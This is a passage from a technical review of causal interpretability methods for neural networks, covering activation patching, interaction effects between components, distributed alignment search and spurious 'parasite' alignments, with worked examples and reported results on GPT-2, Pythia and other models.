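To avoid this kind of selection, researchers can choose the layer, position, size and starting point on one set of pairs and report IIA on another. Mueller and colleagues provide separate sets for training, tuning and testing, and keep one test set private. For the indirect object task, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also measures IIA on new interventions. Held-out pairs can give a clear negative result. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), swaps meant to exchange a carry produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version of a model and 12.5% in another.

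Testing on held-out pairs does not measure what score an arbitrary subspace would get. Wu and colleagues measured that score by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. At a position where the alignment worked well, this lowered IIA for the two boundary checks from 0.83 to 0.53.

They also ran the full search on a LLaMA model with random weights. Depending on the token, IIA reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). DAS had found directions that made the untrained model output "yes" or "no", and it could just as easily find directions for "dog" and "give". When the researchers applied the alignment to the changed prompts, or to a second untrained model, IIA dropped to zero. Testing on new prompts thus showed that the alignment was accidental, which the original score had not revealed.

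Patching the whole activation is a useful control because it involves no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses it to check the size of a learned effect. When the activations differ only slightly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the two-neuron example, patching the direction at 32.5 degrees raises the sum by 1.35, while replacing both neurons raises it by 1.28, because patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.07.

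The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to pick such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks that scores methods by the size of their effect, the median DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. In its own experiments, *Whose Effect Is It?* changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared. A high DAS score on this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated the variable better than other methods.

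## How does nonlinear computation downstream limit these measures?

A patch changes one component's output, but its effect on the answer also depends on what later layers compute from that output. If those layers were linear, a given change to a component's output would have the same effect in every run, and the effects of changing several components would add up. But transformers are nonlinear at every layer, in the attention weights, the MLPs and the normalization step, so a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Because of this nonlinearity, later layers may also respond in ways they never do on real text when a patch puts the network in a state that no input produces.

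### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the first problem to the residual stream. Because each layer adds its update to the stream, information can always reach later layers by a route around the patched component, which they call the bypass. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream that the MLP reads from. For an attention head, it also includes the other heads in the same layer. During a patch, the component's output comes from one input while the bypass still carries information from another, and later layers receive the sum.

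Write δ_M for the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B for the change in what the bypass carries. If the later computation is smooth, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how the effect of changing one entry of the stream depends on the value of another. H̄ is its average over the states between the two ordinary runs and the two patched ones. In words, the interaction is the component's change times the bypass's change times the curvature of the downstream computation.

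The worked example y = x + 2m + 3xm, with m = x, is easy to check. The mediator m is the component and x is the bypass. Raising m by 1 adds 2 + 3x to the output, and this amount grows by 3 for each unit of x, so the curvature is 3 everywhere. When x goes from 0 to 1, both changes are 1 and the interaction is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, the same as the direct calculation gave. Other changes of input give other mixtures:

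| x goes from 0 to | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Interaction | Total effect | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 67% |

Doubling the change in the input doubles the direct and indirect effects but quadruples the interaction between them. A study that compares very similar inputs can therefore find almost no interaction, even in a network where the interaction would outweigh the other two effects for less similar inputs.

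The interaction is exactly zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if the later computation processes them separately and adds the results. The formula requires second derivatives, which the usual activation functions in language models have. A function with a corner, such as max(h₁, h₂), has no second derivative there, but a researcher can still compute its interaction from the four runs.

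Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how the interaction depends on distance in GPT-2 small by gradually moving the patched activations of six attention heads from their values on one input to their values on the other. The interaction grew roughly linearly with distance, rather than with its square, because only the component was moving while the bypass's change stayed fixed. In the worked example, moving m halfway from 0 to 1 would likewise give half the interaction, or 1.5.

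### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers often use patching to rank components by importance. Denoising ranks them by the NIE, and noising ranks them by the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across all attention heads using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

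| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | From Vig and colleagues' study | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
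| Indirect object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. For the two lowest rows, a head's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other.

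Using only pairs of prompts that differ slightly would hide part of the circuit on the indirect object task, even though the two rankings nearly agree on such pairs. When the only change is that the names trade places, all four induction heads, which help the model detect that a name has occurred before, fall outside the top 26 by total indirect effect. One of them ranks second when the new prompt contains no repeated name. The likely reason is that both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repetition, so patching between them reveals little about the heads that help detect it.

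Small interactions in artificial test models are not reassuring either. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because the correct circuit is then known. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own perpendicular part of the residual stream, and later operations read only the variables they need, so most effects simply add. Good results on these models are therefore little evidence that a method can handle the interactions in a trained one.

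### Heads that one ranking misses

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is a good case for checking what each ranking leaves out, because Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of its 26 heads partly by removing whole groups of them. The table shows seven of these heads, named by layer and position within the layer, both counted from zero. Each effect is the change in the difference between the two names' logits, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The ranks are out of all 144 heads.

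| Head | Role | NIE | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by NIE | Rank by total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
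| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, because little else in that run favors the right name. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the network still produces most of the preference. The function max(h₁, h₂) behaves the same way: raising h₁ has a large effect when h₂ is low, but lowering h₁ has little effect when h₂ is high. For L9H6, the other name mover in the table, noising raises the logit difference. A researcher who used only noising would rank L9H6 among the three most harmful heads in the model.

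Negative interaction hides backup heads in the same way. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backups as behaving like name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by NIE, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect. A standard search, which uses noising, would miss some of them.

Ranking by NIE recovers those heads but misses a different group. Nine heads help detect the repeated name. They are the induction heads, the duplicate token heads, and the previous token heads, which pass information from one token to the next. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while NIE ranks only L5H5 that high, in 19th place. Restoring one of these heads in a prompt with no repeated name has almost no effect, because the heads it works with are still in their corrupted state. These heads resemble the aspirin in Pearl's example, which helps only patients who also take the drug.

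The two rankings therefore fail on different heads, and no single score can be right for both groups. The NIE also varies widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's average effect would poorly predict its effect on any particular prompt.

### Patching several components at once

Most studies use single-component scores to choose a group of components, then patch or ablate the whole group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of corrupting a group equals the sum of its members' total indirect effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. In the max(h₁, h₂) network with both components at 1, the joint effect is 1 and each separate effect is 0, so the cross-interaction is 1. If the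 network computes the minimum instead, the joint effect and each separate effect are all 1, so the cross-interaction is −1.

A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit therefore have about 67 million, and testing the heads one at a time reveals none of them.

Interactions between heads can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they corrupted all 144 heads, including those 26, it fell by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, so those heads seem to help. But it raises the difference by 1.08 if the circuit is already corrupted, so the same heads then seem to push the model toward the wrong name.

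This matters for a standard test called faithfulness, in which researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check how much of the behavior survives. The test measures what the outside heads do while the circuit works, so it does not predict what they will do when the circuit fails, which someone forecasting errors would need to know.

In a smaller example, from the later-year task, ablating one early MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating only the next MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined, so each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

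### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as information about how components depend on one another, rather than concluding that researchers should try to remove it. In the indirect object circuit, heads with similar roles mostly have interactions of the same sign, negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that detect repetition. The negative name movers, which make the model less likely to output the right name, also have positive interactions.

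The circuit has four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Cross-interactions between pairs show that each S-inhibition head becomes less effective when a researcher corrupts any one of the nine detection heads, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on the detection heads' output. Corrupting one S-inhibition head also reduces the harm done by each of the two negative name movers by about half.

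The sign of a head's interaction does not show which other heads are responsible. Four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, but corrupting the name movers barely changes the effects of three of them. Those effects should grow if the backups duplicate the name movers' work. The same corruption raises the effect of L10H2, a backup with only a small interaction of its own, from 0.05 to 0.31.

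The method that Gong and colleagues used to find the backups looks for such relationships with fewer measurements. They proved that removing the name movers changes a head's effect by the sum of all the interactions that link the head to the removed group. With three name movers, that sum has seven terms, but a researcher can obtain the total without measuring each term separately. To check whether damage to the model alone could explain their success, they removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths. With these removals, the AUC-ROC for finding the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

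Differences in measurement may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that three of the backups hardly respond. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and scored changes across the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted values from another prompt and scored only the gap between two names. A head could become more influential by the first measure without becoming more helpful by the second.

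Some dependencies between components are simple enough to predict. In their true/false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each later component's contribution at three settings of the key neurons' signal: normal, neutral and fully reversed. The lines predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The slopes are a form of interaction because they describe how one component's contribution changes with the state of another. The network's weights alone gave a fair ranking of the components by steepness, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Beyond full reversal, however, the contributions leveled off, so a line fitted to the natural range of values fails for the many interventions that go outside it.

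### A patch that works through a silent unit

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues use a small network to show how an intervention can produce the expected answer by the wrong route. An activation of four numbers feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

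The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the sum is above zero. It has four natural inputs, two from each class. To turn B into A, mean-difference patching adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
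| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so the intervention has a perfect score. But on the first B input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. The patch shows that the network can output A through unit 3, but no natural input makes it do so.

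Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum drops to zero, and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. The test is less decisive than it looks, because it gives the same result for the second B input, where the patch worked through unit 1, just as a natural A input can. The mixture is also the exact average of the two A activations, yet the network does not classify it as A, so an average of natural states can itself be unnatural.

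Interchange interventions use only values from real inputs, but they can still combine those values in unnatural ways. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap of coordinates will create an unnatural combination unless every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others.

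Their appendix has an example in which such a swap gives the answer a researcher would expect. A network outputs h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄ and bases its decision on the sign. On natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the output. Take the base (1, 1, 1, 1), with output 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with output −1. Replacing only h₂ in the base gives 1 − 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, the source's answer. A researcher could conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although it has no net effect on any natural input. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

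### A change that appears only in another context

A patch can also have a side effect that the test doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit network with a context value, v, and three possible answers, A, B and C. After the patch to the first B input, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C, with ties going to A. If v is 0.5, C scores 0 and the network answers A, as the researcher intended. If v is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network answers C.

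Without the patch, C's score is only v − 1, and C can't win on any natural input until v exceeds 1.25. The patch lowers that threshold to 0.75 through the hidden unit, but tests with small values of v would all succeed. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. They point out that nobody can rule it out completely, because that would mean testing every context. This directly concerns anyone who wants to use a causal measure on new inputs, since a patch can pass every test in one setting and have a different effect in the next.

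### How far patched activations stray

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution. They applied mean-difference patching and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS to the price task that Wu and colleagues had studied. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than sets of natural activations were from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not whether it affected any published conclusion.

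To reduce it, they added a term to the training of distributed alignment search (DAS). For each swap, they average the natural activations of inputs on which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap should produce. In the hierarchical equality task, a swap that should make both equalities False would have as its target the average activation over inputs where neither pair matches. If h* is the patched activation and h_CL is this target, the added loss is

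L_CL = ½‖h* − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h*, h_CL)

The first part of the loss penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. On the price task, giving this loss a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not eliminate them. The toy network supports this warning, since the average of its two A activations is not an A.

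They then asked whether divergence matters for generalization, using artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. The meaningful coordinates placed ten classes on a two-by-five grid, and a small network learned to classify them. The ordinary DAS loss gave a distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 0.997, while a version of the corrective loss that applies only to the learned subspaces gave 0.007 and 0.999. The corrective loss also did better in a harder test, where they learned an alignment on four classes and tried it on four others with different spacing.

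Across 30 trainings, the distance measured in training predicted IIA on held-out classes, with an R² of 0.73. This is one of the few direct links between the quality of an intervention and how well its result carries over. But the effect was small. The fitted line has a slope of −0.34, so a difference of 0.025 in distance, like that between the two losses above, corresponds to less than one percentage point of IIA. The 30 trainings also came from only two sets of classes and three choices of loss, so the correlation may partly reflect the choice of loss. Finally, IIA measures the success of further interventions, not the network's behavior on new inputs without intervention.

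### Harmless divergence

Some departures from the natural range don't affect the model's output. If a later layer computes only h₁ + h₂, adding (1, −1) to the activation leaves that sum unchanged, however unusual the new activation is. Grant and colleagues use the term "behavioral null space" for the set of changes that never affect the output. A departure can also be harmless if the patch changes only the size of a coordinate and later layers use only its sign.

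Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The patch through unit 3 is good evidence that adding a certain vector makes the network answer A, which may be all a developer needs to know to control the model. But it is bad evidence about how the network recognizes A on its own, which is what matters for forecasting, because a forecast concerns runs in which nobody intervenes.

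Researchers therefore need a way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. One candidate is the distance between the patched activation and natural ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this measure on subject-verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she". They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reaches, so the unit stays inactive unless an intervention pushes the model past that threshold. Switching the units off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

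On the pronoun task, two common distance measures were poor at identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway, with an AUC-ROC of 0.21 to 0.46 depending on the model and the type of pathway. Scores below 0.5 mean that these interventions tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a smaller change is enough to alter the decision through a hidden pathway than through the model's own mechanism. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and tests whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

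Liu and Chen's own test limits each MLP neuron downstream of the patch to the range of values seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test had an AUC-ROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, but these are easy cases because that is exactly what the test is designed to detect. In a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural, the AUC-ROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. It helped in some cases to first move the neurons' values toward nearby natural combinations, but for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B no test was reliably better than chance.

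DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended on these pathways when they were of the easier kind. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

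A planted pathway shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the same four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which Liu and Chen barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this method's successes on subject-verb agreement depended heavily on such neurons. These findings are somewhat reassuring about single neurons, but they are not evidence about unnatural combinations of activations, because the statistic detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases involving those combinations.

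### What a study should report

The most useful addition to a patching study is the second direction of patching, because noising and denoising together can show how much of an effect is interaction, while noising alone cannot. This requires one more patched run per component and prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both scores for 71 pairs of prompts. The highest-ranked attention layer had a noising score of about 0.56 but a much lower denoising score, so damaging it disrupted the behavior far more than restoring it brought the behavior back. The study ranks components by the average of the two scores, which can hide this difference. In the worked example, the average is 3.5, the same as for a component with an indirect effect of 3.5 and no interaction.

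*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers, supports both noising, which it describes as a test of necessity, and denoising, which it describes as a test of sufficiency. Those labels hold only for the prompts used, because both results depend on what the bypass carries. A study should describe how its paired prompts differ and ideally repeat the analysis with a second kind of change. It should also report how much the results vary across prompts and state the output scale, since an interaction measured on probabilities can vanish when measured on logits. If the conclusion concerns a group of components, the study should report their joint effect alongside the sum of their separate effects.

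Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge from natural ones in ways that could affect the output, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is a good example of such reporting. Its interventions in a Gemma 3 model left the activation's length between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, while natural activations at the same positions mostly differed from one another by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. The shifts were about equally large at every position tested, but only one position had the causal effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

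Liu and Chen's results show that such a comparison cannot by itself exclude a hidden pathway, because small shifts can activate one. A study that claims to have found the model's own mechanism should also check whether the effect persists when later neurons stay within their natural ranges. It should include a positive control, a planted pathway that the check ought to catch, so readers know which kinds of failure a clean result rules out.

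## Can a representation pass the causal tests when the model does not use it?

Every interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation so that each high-level variable has its own coordinates. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map is a rotation that researchers train to make the interventions succeed. A sufficiently flexible map can make them succeed even in a network that never computes the variable, and this takes less flexibility than first appeared necessary.

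### A map that contains the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which the map can be any invertible function. They proved that a researcher can then align any network with any algorithm for the task it performs, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text or digital images.
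2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

They consider these reasonable for language models. For example, they prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights.

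The hierarchical equality task shows how the proof works. With three possible objects, the task has 81 inputs. Suppose the map sends the activation for input number n to the coordinates (n, n), and the researcher treats the first coordinate as left equality, which is whether the first two objects match. This coordinate identifies the input, so it determines left equality. Swapping it from source input 7 into base input 12 gives (7, 12). No input produces this pair, so the researcher can choose which activation the map turns it back into. The researcher picks any unused activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give for this swap. After the researcher does this for all 6,480 ordered pairs of different inputs, every swap succeeds. The general proof extends this method to a countably infinite set of inputs. Unused activations always remain because the set of possible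 activations is uncountable.

The network contributes almost nothing here because the map stores a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only needs to be able to output True and False.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test this, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output, and measured IIA on held-out pairs.

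On the trained hierarchical equality network, rotations gave the familiar sharp fall in IIA by the third layer. With the reversible network, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The fall may therefore show only that a rotation can no longer separate the two equalities, rather than that the trained network merges them before layer 3, as the fall had suggested. In a network with random weights, IIA stayed at chance with rotations but exceeded 80% with the most complex reversible maps.

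The results on language models were more extreme. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect object task that stores the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. The reversible map aligned the algorithm with all the models, and the alignment was essentially perfect for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because of small models' known tendency to deteriorate late in training, which makes information in their activations harder to reach.

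The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, IIA was near 100% at every step tested, including step 0, so this score can't be measuring what the model learned.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In their experiments, the learned maps worked on held-out sentences containing names seen in training, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences shared no names.

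### Do networks store variables linearly?

Allowing only rotations rules out lookup tables like the one in the proof. But it also assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, so the test will miss any variable that a network stores differently. Without this limit, the test can succeed on anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Much of the evidence favors linear storage, but the studies behind it all assumed linearity from the start, so they could not have found any other kind. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists these studies, which used linear methods to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and board games.

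A clear counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences. The networks used a direction for each symbol and recorded the symbol's position by the size of the activation along that direction. Suppose the first position has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. The sequence "A, B" is then 1 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's, while "A, A" is 1.1 along A's. Because the same directions carry both positions, no fixed subspace holds the second symbol alone, and no rotation of the activations makes it possible to swap that symbol separately.

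DAS can also handle some representations that don't lie along a single direction. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which fits in a two-dimensional subspace, and DAS can swap both dimensions together. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where researchers had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. A possible exception is the country variable in the *MIB* benchmark, on which a nonlinear map outscored DAS.

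The Pythia experiments provide weak evidence in favor of linear maps. The eight-layer map's IIA was near 100% throughout training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would expect if the linear map were tracking something the model had learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so this map too may have learned part of the task.

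### The dispute over subspace patching

Even swapping a single direction, which gives the map far less freedom, can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued this in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2023) and called the result an "interpretability illusion". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two directions involved: one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one, which doesn't vary with the input but would change the output if something moved it.

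A network with three hidden units is enough to produce the effect. On input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero on every input, so the network's answer comes entirely from h₃.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
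| Base after swapping h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, but swapping the direction halfway between them gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, an IIA of 100%. The difference between the first unit's source and base values determines how far the swap moves the activation, and this movement activates the second unit. The third unit, which the network normally uses, stays at its base value.

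Makelov and colleagues consider such a result unfaithful to the model because it exploits the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues argues that a genuine representation can also lie at an angle to the null space, so using part of the null space does not make a result wrong. Suppose a network holds (x, x) and outputs h₂. Its activations vary only along the direction (0.71, 0.71), so that is the obvious place to say x is stored. Swapping the value along that direction also changes h₁, which the output ignores, but few people would call the result an illusion. Sutter, Minder and colleagues add that, according to the reply, the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

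The obvious difference between the two networks is the first one's dormant unit, but whether anything is dormant depends on the choice of coordinates. In the three-unit network, let a = 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and b = 0.71(h₁ − h₂). The output is then 1.41a − 1.41b + h₃, and nothing is dormant, since a and b both vary with x and affect the output, though their effects always cancel. A defender of the swap could say that a does carry x and affect the output, while b cancels that effect. Interventions alone cannot show which description is right, because both give the same outputs for every intervention.

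The descriptions do differ in how useful they are for forecasting. If a new kind of input made the first and third units disagree, the output would follow the third, and a forecast based on *a* would be wrong. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the published critique and the reply, so the disagreement is not simply between the method's supporters and its critics.

### Parasite features

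A dormant direction is grounds for suspicion, because a swap that uses it pushes the network into a state that no input produces. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that a spurious alignment can work without a dormant direction, by connecting two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes.

They illustrate this with a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural, and ignores the subject's gender. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no connections to later layers, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A researcher then tests the absurd hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

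Let g be the value of the new neuron and s the activation along the direction that controls the verb. The value of s is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the model writes "are" if s is above zero. "The man next to the counter" has g = −1 and s = −1, and "The woman next to the counter" has g = 1 and s = −1. The table shows what happens to the first sentence when the second is the source.

| Map | Coordinate swapped | Coordinate kept | Result (g, s) | Verb |
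|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change of coordinates | g | s | (1, −1) | "is" |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.71(g + s) | 0.71(s − g) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Linear map | g | s − g | (1, 1) | "are" |

The first and third maps both swap g but keep different quantities fixed. If the researcher keeps s − g fixed, raising g by 2 also raises s by 2, and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap, from the man into the woman, lowers s to −3, so the verb stays singular, as the hypothesis predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

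A general linear map can do this because it can read the difference between two inputs along one direction and write the change along another:

h* = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

This is the DAS formula for a single direction, except that w replaces r as the direction for writing, and the only constraint is r · w = 1. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), but the second entry of w could be arbitrarily large. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector of length 1, so no rotation can raise s by more than half of the difference in g. In the example, the largest possible increase brings s exactly to zero. If the two genders were twice as far apart, a rotation would also succeed.

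Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a general version for each kind of map. An invertible linear map can build a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs into two groups and another controls the output. The proof requires the groups to be tight enough relative to how far the inputs lie from the thresholds at which the output changes. The two directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated things. A rotation can also build a parasite feature, but under stricter conditions, including a distance between the groups that is large compared with the range of values along the controlling direction.

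### Which maps found parasites in real models

To test this on trained models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the whole activation, applied a linear map to the first two coordinates, and swapped one of them. For tasks without a single right answer, they measured how much a swap raised the probability of the intended word relative to its alternative. The table shows their logarithmic scores as typical multiples, using the best layer when they tested several.

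| Relation tested | Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender to verb number | Qwen2-1.5b | 8 times | 17 times |
| Gender to verb number | GPT-2 medium | 13 times | 12 times |
| Topic to sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 37 times |
| Subject number to verb number (genuine) | Pythia-1b | Not reported | 74 times |

In Pythia-1b, the main model for the gender task, the more flexible map also had a much stronger effect than the rotation. But rotations also gave misleading results in every model, and in GPT-2 medium they did slightly better than the more flexible map. Restricting a search to rotations therefore does not guarantee that the model uses the representation it finds.

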